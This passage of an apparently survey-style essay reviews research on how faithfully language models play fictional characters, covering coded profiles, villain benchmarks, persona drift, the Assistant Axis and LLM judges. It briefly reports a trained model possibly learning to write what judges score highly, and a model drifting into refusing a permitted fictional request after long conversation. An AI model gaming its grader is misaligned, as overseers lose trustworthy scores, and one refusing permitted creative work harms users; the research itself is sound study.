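The Actor trains on the judge's scores and doesn't have to reproduce the author's reply. On CoSER's test, with GPT-4o as the judge, this training raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's score from 43.9 to 58.6 and Qwen2.5 7B's from 51.4 to 59.1. The gain for LLaMA is about four times CoSER-8B's gain from imitating novelists. But the same LLaMA model started at 53.0 in CoSER's own experiments, so some of the apparent advantage may come from the set-up. The Actor may also have learned to write what judges score highly, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

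### A profile written as code

Other researchers leave the role-playing model's parameters alone and change the form of the material. An ordinary profile is a page of prose, and the model must work out for itself which sentences matter in the current scene. Peng and Shang have GPT-4.1 do most of this work in advance by turning each paragraph of the profile into a short computer program. A statement that a character, X, becomes outraged whenever someone insults him turns into this rule:

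```
if check_condition(scene, "Is X being insulted?"):
    triggered_statements.append("X becomes outraged")
```

When the scene begins, the program puts the question to the role-playing model, which answers yes, no or unknown. If the answer is yes, the program adds the statement to a list. After running all the programs, the model writes its response $r$ from the scene $s$ and the collected statements:

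$$r = \text{LLM}\big(s \mid f_1(s), f_2(s), \ldots, f_N(s)\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is the program made from the $i$-th paragraph. The model only has to answer simple questions and then write, instead of reasoning about the whole profile at once. If the character loses his temper at the wrong moment, a developer can find the faulty rule and edit it. The program can also include chance, so that a character makes a joke one time in ten, which language models are bad at doing from a written instruction.

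Peng and Shang tested this on 83 characters from six works, including *A Game of Thrones* and *Fullmetal Alchemist*, using 5,141 scenes from summaries on Fandom, a fan wiki site. The model had to predict what the character would do next. GPT-4.1 scored each prediction 100 if it agreed with what the character actually did, 50 if it neither agreed nor conflicted, and 0 if it conflicted.

| Material given to LLaMA 3.1 8B | Main characters | Minor characters |
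|---|---|---|
| Scene only | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| Prose profile | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Profile as code | 68.4 | 69.9 |

The prose profile helped little. For the main characters of *A Game of Thrones*, it lowered the score from 64.9 to 61.5, while the coded version of the same profile raised it to 67.5. So a model can be given the right information and still fail to use it. Code also helped a model with only 1 billion parameters, raising its score for main characters from 56.0 to 58.4, or to 60.2 when a small separate model answered the yes-or-no questions.

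These scores measure what characters do, not how they sound, because the reference actions come from plot summaries. Code worked better for schemers such as Littlefinger in *A Game of Thrones*, whose behaviour changes with the circumstances, while prose worked better for emotionally expressive characters such as Winry in *Fullmetal Alchemist*. A rule that fires whenever its condition holds suits Forster's flat characters. Mrs. Micawber's loyalty, for example, could be written as such a rule if the condition were narrow enough.

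Such rules depend only on the present scene, but an insult affects a calm man differently from an angry one. *Codified Finite-State Machines for Role-Playing* (Peng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording the character's current state. A finite-state machine, a standard device in video games, is a list of states with rules for moving between them. For example, Mario is small until he picks up a Super Mushroom, then super until an enemy hits him. In this method, a language model reads the character's profile, lists the important states and writes the code for the transitions.

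The main example is Jotaro Kujo, the taciturn hero of the manga *JoJo's Bizarre Adventure*. An enemy has approached, and he is in the state "alert". When the enemy threatens him, the program checks this event against its questions, finds that a threat takes Jotaro from "alert" to "combat", and stores the new state. The model then writes his next line with "combat" in its instructions, and he remarks wearily that he'll have to deal with this opponent.

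A second version allows for doubt about the state by assigning each one a probability. If $P_i$ is the probability that the character is now in state $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the latest event moves him from $i$ to $j$, the new probability of state $j$ is

$$P'_j = \sum_i P_i \, p_{ij}$$

Suppose Jotaro is alert with probability 0.8 and neutral with probability 0.2, and a threat would send him into combat with probability 0.9 if he is alert and 0.5 if he is neutral. The probability of combat is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so the model plays him as ready to fight.

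Peng and colleagues found that models prompted directly with a series of events often confused such states, even in Mario's simple case. On the same 83 characters as before, both versions of the method made behaviour more consistent than prompting did. A state such as "angry" still doesn't specify whether the character shows the anger, so the writer of the profile, or the model reading the profile, has to decide.

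### Settling the content before the style

*Test-Time-Matching* addresses voice, which the coded profiles leave out. It assumes that personality and memory determine what characters say, and that style determines how they say it. For example, one character might agree by saying "Wow, I agree with you", while a more stubborn one might say "Well, well, well, I have to admit that you're right." The method therefore generates a plain reply first and adds the style last.

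The question to Mrs. Micawber about Plymouth shows how this would work. In the first stage, the model uses a summary of her personality and background to answer, in deliberately neutral language, that she is going with her husband. In the second, it looks for possible errors and gaps in that reply, searches a database made from the whole book, and adds what it finds, such as the family's hopes for the Custom House. In the third, it divides the reply into sentences, finds lines of hers with a similar meaning, and rewrites each sentence in the style of those lines. For the sentence about going with her husband, the search might well return her vow never to desert Mr. Micawber.

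The method is an argument against training a model on authentic dialogue, but its last stage still needs the dialogue the character's author wrote, so it works poorly for a character with few lines. Without enough lines, the model borrows from unrelated ones and changes the meaning of the reply. The researchers also noticed that language models wrote generic, cautious descriptions of personality unless the prompt forced them to be specific.

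Twelve general readers and five linguistics experts rated conversations with six characters, including Hermione Granger and Elizabeth Bennet, on a scale from 0 to 10. These are their scores for consistency with the character:

| Method | General readers | Linguistics experts |
|---|---|---|
| Test-Time-Matching, on Qwen3-32B | 7.26 | 6.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.99 | 6.10 |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 6.50 | 5.43 |
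| CoSER-70B | 6.31 | 6.07 |
| GPT-4o | 5.79 | 4.97 |

The pipeline raised the same 32-billion-parameter model's score by 0.8 points among general readers and by one point among experts. With it, the model scored higher than CoSER, a model twice its size trained on book dialogue. However, the sample is small, with one conversation per character and method, and CoSER could play only the three English characters. Some raters found the pipeline's long replies tiring, and the experts preferred Gemini's conversation overall.

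In a second experiment, 21 people tried to spot a machine-written line among real lines by the same character. They succeeded 24.8% of the time when an ordinary Qwen2.5 model wrote the line and 15.5% of the time when the pipeline did. Guessing would have succeeded 25% of the time if each set contained three real lines and one fake. The pipeline's lower rate means that readers tended to accept its line as genuine and suspect a real one, perhaps because the rewriting had added many of the habits they expected, which would make the line convincing but not necessarily faithful to the character.

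### Newer general models on book-based tests

If good material is enough, newer and stronger general models should eventually overtake older ones trained on book dialogue, and on CoSER's test they have. CoSER-70B nearly tied with GPT-4o in CoSER's own experiments, but *MemRole* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same test with GPT-5.5 as the judge, found it about 24 points behind GPT-5.4. The table gives average scores from two later studies that used the test. Judges score very differently, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

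| Study and judge | General models | Trained on book dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.5 | Claude 4.6 Opus 62.10, Gemini 3 Pro 61.92, GPT-5.4 60.41 | CoSER-70B 36.21 |
| Gao and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen2.5 14B 24.69, LLaMA 3.1 8B 7.35 | CoSER-8B 19.79 |

A 24-point gap is too large to put down to chance. GPT-5.5 might favour the style of recent models, but it didn't rank its own company's model first. *EvolvingWorld*, which follows characters over several scenes, found a similar result. Claude 4.6 Opus averaged 94.97, while models of 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on CoSER's data scored far lower on several measures. The difference in size alone could explain that result.

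The gap almost disappears on *CharacterBench*, which isn't based on scenes from books. *Character-R1* (2026) reports scores of 3.87 for Claude 4 Opus, 3.79 for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.67 for CoSER-8B. But an untrained Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.73, slightly above GPT-4o, so the test may be poor at distinguishing strong models from weak ones.

The author's dialogue can still be useful. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, CoSER-8B scored more than 12 points higher than LLaMA 3.1 8B, the general model of the same size and family. CoSER-8B lost to the larger Qwen2.5 14B mainly on character fidelity (30.8 to 43.0), but scored higher on human-likeness (7.0 to 3.9). Gao and colleagues warn against taking CoSER-8B's poor result on their multiple-choice test as a sign that it is worse at role-play in general. Human raters in Li and colleagues' study also preferred CoSER-70B to Qwen3-32B, a newer but smaller general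 model, by 6.05 to 5.21.

Li and colleagues combine authentic and synthetic training data. They take the dialogue from 75 novels and have a language model write the reasoning that leads from the character's memories to each line. Ordinary scene descriptions often give away what the character is about to decide, so they remove such hints from the prompt. A version of Qwen3-32B trained this way improved by 15.2 points on their test of memory in role-play and performed about as well as GPT-5.4. They built the test with the same process as the training data, which probably helped, but the test scenes are from novels that the model had not trained on.

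## The case that assistant training flattens characters

Training on authentic dialogue and writing better prompts both give a model something it lacks. Other researchers think the model already has what it needs to play a character, but that its training as an assistant interferes. Developers train chat models to be helpful, honest, warm and explicit, and many characters are none of these things. Iago has to convince Othello that he is honest while repeatedly lying to him, and Mrs. Micawber has to miss the point of a simple question. Assistant training would push a model to make Iago franker and Mrs. Micawber more sensible.

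After training a model on sample conversations, developers usually add preference tuning, which trains it on pairs of answers to favour the one that people, or another model, preferred. Many then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which reinforces correct answers to maths or coding problems. Preference tuning could harm role-play because people tend to prefer kind and honest answers. Reinforcement learning could harm it by rewarding whatever writing style most often leads to a correct answer.

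### From paragons to villains

If assistant training flattens characters, it should flatten villains most. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Good to be Bad* with Moral RolePlay, a benchmark they built from CoSER's scenes. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how fully each scene was described and dropped those with too little detail. Gemini also assigned each character several traits from a list of 77 and one of four moral levels.

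| Level | Description | Share of portrayals | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | Virtuous and altruistic, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists | Put their own interests first, without necessarily being malicious | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains | Set out to harm others or cause chaos, like Joffrey Baratheon in *A Game of Thrones* | 2.6% | 2.62 |

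Villains made up a tiny share of the 54,591 portrayals, so the researchers drew a balanced test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level. They tested 18 models and variants, most released in 2025. They gave each one the character's profile, the scene and an instruction to perform as "an expert actor". The instruction was meant to make clear that this was a performance, so that a low score would reflect poor acting and not a refusal to play the part.

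An LLM judge listed every point at which the portrayal contradicted the character's traits and rated each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the deductions, $D_m$ is the largest single deduction and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for the fact that a longer part offers more chances to slip. A character who speaks six times and makes one mistake of severity 3 scores 5 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 4.1.

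Average scores fell at every step down the moral scale. They fell by 0.43 from flawed but good characters to egoists, but by only 0.09 from egoists to villains. The larger drop at egoists is a little surprising if the cause is training against harmful content, because an egoist can be selfish for a whole scene without saying anything dangerous. The pattern fits better with a general habit of being considerate, which would interfere as soon as a character stops caring about other people.

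The pattern was the same whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was playing the character. Letting models reason before answering didn't help either. Among the seven models that could answer with or without reasoning, the average for villains was 2.57 with it and 2.59 without it.

### How scheming becomes shouting

Yi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scene between Maeve and Erawan, two villains from Sarah J. Maas's *Throne of Glass* novels. Maeve, a manipulative queen, wants to get into Erawan's tower. In the book she tries to seduce him by changing shape to look like other women, but he turns her down because she is his brother's wife.

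Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on, turned this into a shouting match. Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool" and reveals the location of a key she should have bargained with. Erawan, who is supposed to be paranoid and strategic, flies into a rage, shoves her and threatens to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, kept the scene a battle of wits, with Maeve smiling and probing for weaknesses while Erawan tested what she had to offer. The judge deducted 16 points from Claude's version and 8 from GLM's. Before the bonus for turns, the scoring formula gives Claude's Maeve 0.5 and GLM's 2.6.

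Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than it discourages ordinary aggression. The model's angry Maeve is still recognisably a villain, but she fits the definition of caricature because the model has exaggerated her hostility and dropped the cunning that distinguishes her from other villains.

To see whether this happens more widely, the researchers calculated the average penalty for characters with each trait. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral and 3.16 for positive ones. Among the negative traits of villains, the highest penalties went to hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52). Yi and colleagues conclude that models cope better with villains driven by arrogance or ambition than with manipulative ones. Their own figures support this only in part:

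| Trait | Penalty among egoists | Penalty among villains |
|---|---|---|
| Arrogant | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| Ambitious | 3.33 | 3.51 |
| Manipulative | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Cruel | 3.46 | 3.33 |
| Loyal | 3.59 | 3.74 |

Arrogance was slightly easier than manipulation at both levels. Ambition was easier among egoists but harder among villains. Loyalty, which assistant training has no obvious reason to suppress, had a higher penalty than any of the vices. These figures are weak evidence about any single trait because the villains in the test had almost seven traits each, so a deceitful character's penalty may have come from a mistake about some other trait.

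Jun and colleagues have somewhat better evidence because they sorted characters separately by each field of the profile. As they put more immoral characters into a scene, scores fell most steeply when the immorality lay in the characters' motivations, particularly their goals and moral values. Personality traits such as extraversion made much less difference, so a model can apparently reproduce a villain's manner even when it loses the villain's motivations.

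These results suggest why a model might play a more complicated character as mainly proud. A model can express pride openly by having the character say that the company is beneath him, which clearly follows the profile. To express deceit, it must write a line whose plain meaning is false and keep the deception up for several turns. To express affection that a character is ashamed of, it must leave the important thing unsaid. A good profile of Mr. Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice* would contain all of these traits, but pride fits most easily into an explicit, truthful style of writing. The same style could lead a model to make Cersei Lannister announce the anger she is supposed to conceal. None of these studies tested this whole explanation, but it would account for how a model could identify all of a character's traits and still perform only the most obvious ones.

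The villains that were easiest for models to play are mixed evidence for the idea. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive brawler in *Trainspotting*, had a penalty of 1.29, while the cold and manipulative Kate in *East of Eden* had 3.70. But Lilith in *City of Glass*, whose listed traits include manipulative and wise, was also among the five easiest, at 1.89.

### Chat ability and villainy

General weakness doesn't seem to explain why models play villains badly. Yi and colleagues compared their villain scores with the Arena leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by people's choices between anonymous answers. Across all 18 entries, the correlation between the two rankings is almost exactly zero. GLM-4.6 came first for villains but tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first on Arena but came fourteenth for villains. But most of the entries were near the top of Arena,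 so the comparison can't show whether a really weak chatbot would also play villains badly.

Yi and colleagues also argue that strongly aligned models are affected most, citing the low rankings of the Claude models. But they infer how strongly each model was aligned from its reputation, and the rest of the ranking doesn't fit their argument very well. Qwen3-Max came last, just below DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 also had the largest drops from flawed but good characters to egoists, at 0.65 and 0.56, compared with 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

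Villains are not the only characters that models play less faithfully. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) gave GPT-4o personas with high, neutral or low levels of traits such as openness. The model was most faithful to the socially desirable personas, but on one measure it did worst with the neutral ones, such as a person who is neither open-minded nor closed-minded. These neutral personas are harmless. The model may struggle with them because a middling trait gives it nothing obvious to perform.

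### Drifting back to the assistant

A model can begin a conversation well in character and lose the character later. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models ranged from small open ones with 4 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user interviewed the character in half of the conversations, and in the other half asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan for Lyon.

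The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut, to see how conversation length affected the answers. An LLM judge rated knowledge, style and consistency, and agreed substantially with one of the researchers on a sample of 250 ratings.

All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and fell further when the user wanted practical help. In personality tests, the models' answers also moved away from the character's profile and towards those the same model gave with no role. By the end, a tool for finding distinctive word patterns found 41% fewer patterns separating a model's responses in character from its responses with no role.

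In one example, Gemma 3 played Mary Sibley, a witch in the television series *Salem*. When asked at the start how to stage a massacre for a TV show, it answered in her voice and dwelt on the silence and the smell of blood. After 102 rounds, it refused to help with a massacre "even for a fictional TV show".

This drift fits the view that the Assistant is the character a model falls back on, but it doesn't show that assistant training causes the drift. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that accumulating dialogue dilutes the character description at the top of the prompt. If so, any model would return to its default, whatever that was. Assistant training would explain why the default is the Assistant, but the model would drift towards it because of the conversation's length. Larger models stayed in character better, although the decline was still significant in the largest.

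### The direction away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues turned the difference they had found between Assistant-like roles and the rest into something they could adjust. They averaged the model's activity when it answered as itself, averaged its activity across all the roles it fully took on, and subtracted one from the other:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The resulting direction $a$ is called the Assistant Axis. Adding a multiple of $a$ to the model's activity while it writes pushes the model towards the Assistant, and subtracting one pushes it away.

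The researchers also pushed models away from the Assistant persona in roles that models usually adopt only halfway, such as economist and debugger. Qwen 3 32B, told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, first replied that Alibaba had developed it. When pushed away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. When pushed harder, it began talking about making sense of the world and becoming free. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B also shifted into mystical, poetic prose when pushed hard enough, whatever the prompt had asked for. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, suggests in its summary of the work that this may be what "average role-playing" looks like.

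A model that stays too close to the Assistant gives Heathcliff a consultant's manner, while one that moves too far away may give him the same theatrical voice as every ghost and prophet. Moving away from the Assistant makes a model more likely to adopt another persona, but not any particular one. Lu and colleagues used broad types such as jester and hermit, so they didn't measure whether a push in either direction improves the portrayal of an established character.

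Their recordings of long conversations help explain the drift in *Persistent Personas?*. Coding questions and practical requests kept a model near the Assistant, while emotional confessions and requests for a specific authorial voice moved it away. The model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. A user who keeps asking a character for recipes and travel plans is therefore sending the kind of message that brings out the Assistant.

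Lu and colleagues also developed a method called activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the Assistant. It cut harmful responses to one set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They didn't include a test of role-play, where performance would be most likely to drop.

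### When the role and the assistant disagree

*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do when a role's interests conflict with an assistant's values. The researchers used GPT-4o to expand about 8,000 one-sentence descriptions of invented people into full profiles, and then write a dilemma for each at three levels of difficulty. For example, a trade compliance officer discovers a minor violation, and reporting it could delay an urgent shipment. One option serves the value GPT-4o assigned to the role, and the other serves the ethical value.

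The model chooses an option and explains why. An LLM judge then sorts the answer into one of four categories, depending on which side the model chose and whether it seriously considered the other side. The main measure is the share of answers that favour the role:

$$\text{DBR} = \frac{RF + RC}{RF + RC + AC + AF}$$

$RF$ counts the answers that follow the role without hesitation, and $AF$ counts those that follow the assistant's values without hesitation. $RC$ and $AC$ count the answers that make the same respective choices after weighing both sides.

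Of 17 models, 12 favoured the role less than half the time. GPT-4.1 favoured it in 59% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 13%. GPT-5 mini usually acknowledged the case for the role before deciding against it. The choices hardly changed with the difficulty of the dilemma, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign that models apply a fixed preference instead of working out what the person they are playing would do.

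As a remedy, they fine-tuned two small models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, on answers that favoured the role. They also tried preference tuning, using answers that favoured the assistant's values as the rejected examples. Both methods made the models favour the role more often in all eight categories of role, while asking the models to reason step by step had a small and unreliable effect. Both models did slightly worse on some other tests after training. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by about 3 points, and Llama lost 2 to 3 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Scores on an older role-playing test didn't improve, and Qwen's fell slightly after ordinary fine-tuning, so the training improved the models' decisions without improving their voice.

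The remedy shows that a fairly small amount of training can change the preference. The new preference may not be more faithful, though, because GPT-4o invented the role's values specifically to oppose the ethical ones. A real compliance officer might well report the violation, since that is the job. An established character's choices can be checked against the book. Jean Valjean gives himself up to save an innocent man, so a model that had learned to put a character's own advantage first would get him wrong.

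### Separating the training from everything else

The main objection to this argument is that most of the evidence comes from finished models. GLM-4.6 and Claude Opus 4.1 differ in size, pretraining data and every later step of training, so a difference between them can't be attributed to any one of these. Villains may also be harder to write well than heroes, and a model never trained as an assistant might have the same trouble. Yi and colleagues, Luz de Araujo and colleagues and *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* all leave this question open. Lai and colleagues did compare models before and after training, but the training they added was their own remedy.

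Jun and colleagues came closest to isolating the cause. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, had released versions from before and after preference tuning, and Jun and colleagues ran both on scenes in the style of CoSER's test:

| | Before preference tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Character fidelity, moral characters | 15.88 | 16.67 |
| Character fidelity, immoral characters | 13.44 | 7.01 |
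| Average of all measures, moral characters | 19.70 | 25.42 |
| Average of all measures, immoral characters | 15.37 | 17.79 |

Preference tuning made the scenes better overall, even those with mostly immoral characters, but it roughly halved the immoral characters' fidelity to their profiles. Before preference tuning, the gap in fidelity between moral and immoral characters was not statistically significant. A later round of training with verifiable rewards improved the overall scores somewhat but did not close the gap. The experiment covered only one family of models, and the version before preference tuning had already learned to follow instructions from sample conversations, so the results show the effect of only one step of assistant training.

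Jun and colleagues also rewrote profiles to make the same characters immoral. Qwen3-235B's score fell by 22 points, far more than the 8-point gap between its moral and immoral characters in the main test. Rewriting characters to be moral raised its score by only 3.5 points. The direction of these changes supports their argument, but the size of the drop suggests that the rewriting itself also lowered the score, perhaps by leaving the character at odds with the scene.

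Their remedy provides a different kind of evidence. At each step, the model scores possible next words twice, once with the full profile and once with a version from which the immoral parts have been removed. The method then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{z} = z_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{clean}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a word that scores 2 with the full profile and 1 with the cleaned one ends up with 3. Scoring words this way raised the fidelity of immoral characters from 6.4 to 14.4 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 in Mistral Small, without further training. The immoral parts of the profile were evidently already affecting the models' output, but too weakly. An instruction to stay in character raised the immoral characters' average in Qwen3-8B by only 0.8 points and lowered the moral characters' average by 1.6.

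Training can also weaken role-play when the training has nothing to do with morality. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments that each started from the same version of LLaMA 3.1 8B and trained it on school maths problems. Before this training, the model scored 3.19 on a five-point measure of how consistently it kept to an assigned persona. Training with verifiable rewards reduced the score to 3.06, and fine-tuning on written solutions reduced it to 2.53.

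They explain the effect of the rewards with a simplified model in which each answer has a style $s$. Training changes the probability of that style on a problem $x$ as follows:

$$\pi^*(s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\left[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu(s, x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the style's probability before training, $\mu(s,x)$ is how often that style leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ controls how close the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer like a textbook, which is right 90% of the time, or like a rambling storyteller, who is right 30% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, training makes the textbook style 70% likely and the storyteller style 30% likely, even though nothing in training labeled the storyteller style as bad.

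Oh and colleagues then repeated the maths training with a randomly chosen persona in each prompt, still rewarding only correct answers, and the consistency score rose to 3.41, above where it had started. The differences are fairly small and the personas were general types, but the result suggests that the loss comes from having the model respond in a single manner throughout training, and that developers could avoid much of it by varying the roles.

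All these experiments began with models that were already assistants to some degree. Lu and colleagues also studied the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When they pushed these models along the Assistant Axis and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to", the models increasingly described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. In Gemma, the main differences between roles were also nearly identical before and after assistant training. The contrast between a helpful professional and a trickster therefore seems to come largely from pretraining, while assistant training places the model at the helpful end. Lu and colleagues did not have the pretrained models play characters from books, so it remains unclear how well they would have played Maeve or Mr. Darcy before assistant training.

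## How fidelity is scored and how far the scores can be trusted

Most of the results so far depend on an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's portrayal. Researchers use such judges mainly because human rating is slow. Wang and colleagues found that an annotator needed about 15 minutes to rate seven models' versions of one scene. Their main comparison covers 21 models, each performing 200 scenes three times. At that pace, rating every performance would take about 450 hours.

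A multiple-choice test such as LifeChoice needs no judge because the book supplies the right answer. But it only shows which decision a model would pick for a character. Evaluating how the character talks in an open-ended scene requires some way of grading the scene.

### How CoSER scores a scene

In CoSER's test, the model being tested performs a scene that CoSER-70B and GPT-4o help run. CoSER-70B chooses who speaks next and can end the scene before the 20-turn limit, and GPT-4o describes the surroundings, such as a crowd's reactions. Because CoSER-70B partly directs every scene, it might have a slight advantage when it is the model being tested.

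GPT-4o then acts as the judge. It receives the plot summary, the description of the scene, the profiles, the original conversation and a list of possible flaws. Wang and colleagues don't ask it for a score. They ask it to list flaws with severities from 1 to 5, as Yi and colleagues later did in Moral RolePlay, in a separate request for each of four dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples of flaws |
|---|---|
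| Human-likeness | The character has no goals, behaves like a helpful AI assistant, or states every feeling instead of using subtext |
| Character fidelity | The vocabulary doesn't suit the character's background, or the character knows about later events |
| Storyline quality | The dialogue repeats itself, goes nowhere or contradicts itself |
| Storyline consistency | The characters react differently from how they do in the original conversation |

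The score for each dimension is

$$s = 100 - 5\sum_{f} v_f + 1.5\,T$$

where $v_f$ is the severity of flaw $f$ and $T$ is the number of turns in the scene. The overall score is the average of the four dimensions.

The last term corrects for length, like the bonus for turns in Moral RolePlay. Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to 1,200 uncorrected scores and found that the score fell by about 1.6 points with each extra turn, so they add back 1.5 points per turn. The line starts at 59 rather than 100, so even a very short scene would lose about 40 points. A single moderate flaw, with a severity of 3, lowers the score by 15 points, as much as ten turns add.

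The formula also helps show how large the earlier differences are. CoSER-70B scored about 3.6 points higher than the LLaMA model it was built on. If the scenes were equally long, that is 0.7 in total severity per dimension, or less than one minor flaw per scene. The averages varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs, so the improvement is real on GPT-4o's scale, but a reader of a single scene might not notice it. The 24-point gap between GPT-5.4 and CoSER-70B in *MemRole* would be about one severe flaw per dimension.

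### A scene from *Pride and Prejudice*

Wang and colleagues print GPT-4o's critique of a scene between Elizabeth Bennet and her father, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed it. Under storyline consistency, the critique lists four flaws:

- Mr. Bennet is less sarcastic and more sincere than in the original conversation (severity 3).
- Elizabeth talks openly about how her feelings for Mr. Darcy have changed (3).
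- The scene resolves with her expressing affection and admiration for Darcy (4).
- Mr. Bennet shows deep concern and joins in a sentimental exchange (4).

The severities add up to 14. With 20 turns, the score is

$$100 - 5 \times 14 + 1.5 \times 20 = 60$$

which is the score that Wang and colleagues report. The critique doesn't give the number of turns, but 20 is the maximum and the only number that produces 60. It also produces the right score for character fidelity, where the severities of the three flaws add up to 10 and the score is 80.

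The length correction added 30 points to each of these scores. Without it, the scene would have scored 30 for consistency and 50 for fidelity. By the same formula, a 20-turn scene with no flaws would score 130. A fidelity score of 80 therefore doesn't mean the portrayal was 80% faithful, and the scores are only useful for comparing performances.

The critique makes much the same two complaints under all four dimensions, that Elizabeth voices her feelings too openly and that Mr. Bennet is too tender. The complaint about Elizabeth appears under human-likeness as "speaks aloud all her thoughts and emotions", under character fidelity as admitting her feelings to her father, and under storyline quality as doing so without enough build-up. The instructions also tell the judge to count some uncharacteristic reactions under both fidelity and consistency. The four scores are therefore far from independent,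 and one misreading of a character could lower all of them.

GPT-4o seems to have read this scene correctly. The description of the original fits a late chapter in which Mr. Bennet, highly amused, reads Elizabeth a letter about her rumoured engagement to Darcy, and she has to laugh along, so a confession would ruin the scene. Two chapters later, though, she tells her father in tears that she loves Darcy, and he answers her seriously and affectionately. The critique's description of his tenderness as "not typical of his character in the book" is fair for the first of these chapters but would be misleading for the second. A judge without the original conversation could easily confuse the two scenes.

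Wang and colleagues also remove the model's inner thoughts before the judge, GPT-4o, scores the performance. If a model has Elizabeth laugh while privately wanting to cry, GPT-4o receives only the laugh. It can lower the score if she says too much, but it can't assess whether the model captured what she was hiding. Writing the thoughts still seems to improve the lines that are judged, since GPT-4o's own average as an actor fell from 59.95 to 56.89 when Wang and colleagues had it perform without them.

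### How often judges agree with people

Wang and colleagues compared the judges' preferences with those of the people who had rated seven models on 60 scenes. For each pair of performances by two models, they checked whether the judge and the human rater preferred the same one. Guessing would match the human half the time. They left out pairs that the human had scored within 1 point of each other on the ten-point scale, and pairs that the automatic method had scored within 5%.

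| Scoring method | Agreement with the human rater |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o, without the original conversation | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o, without the list of flaws | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, without the original conversation | 77.2% |
| BLEU | 75.3% |

GPT-4o, the default judge, disagreed with the human raters on almost a third of the pairs, even though the closest pairs had been removed. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did considerably better. BLEU, a formula from 2002, only counts the short word sequences that a text shares with a reference, in this case the original dialogue. Surprisingly, it also agreed with the human raters more often than GPT-4o did.

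Part of the reason may be that the raters, who had the original conversation in front of them, also favored performances that resembled it. BLEU also puts CoSER-70B, the raters' favorite, well ahead of GPT-4o (10.1 to 5.9). But it puts the small CoSER model far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet (9.4 to 5.2), while the raters clearly preferred Claude. A model could also score well on BLEU by reciting the book.

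The 77.5% figure is hard to judge because each scene had only one rater, so there is no human agreement rate to compare it with. The percentages also cover somewhat different pairs, since each method's own close calls were excluded.

The judges' scores appear to match human scores better when averaged over many scenes. The seven models form 21 pairs. GPT-4o's averages put 18 of these pairs in the same order as the human averages, and DeepSeek-R1's put 20. Averaging partly cancels out mistakes about individual scenes, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference for one kind of writing.

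### The winner depends on the judge

Wang and colleagues had three judges score the same seven models. Here are the three strongest:

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CoSER-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **58.5** | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.4 | **54.8** | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.1 | 40.7 | **47.7** |

CoSER-70B, Claude and GPT-4o each come first once. The human raters ranked them in that order, which none of the judges reproduced. Which of the three counts as the best role-player therefore depends partly on the judge.

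The comparison between the two small models is much more stable across judges. CoSER-8B beat the LLaMA model it was built on by 4.3 points with GPT-4o as the judge, 7.3 with DeepSeek-R1 and 9.1 with DeepSeek-V3, and the human raters preferred it too. The benefit of training a small model on authentic dialogue therefore doesn't depend on using GPT-4o as the judge. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing models from the same series because models from different companies may know the books to different degrees.

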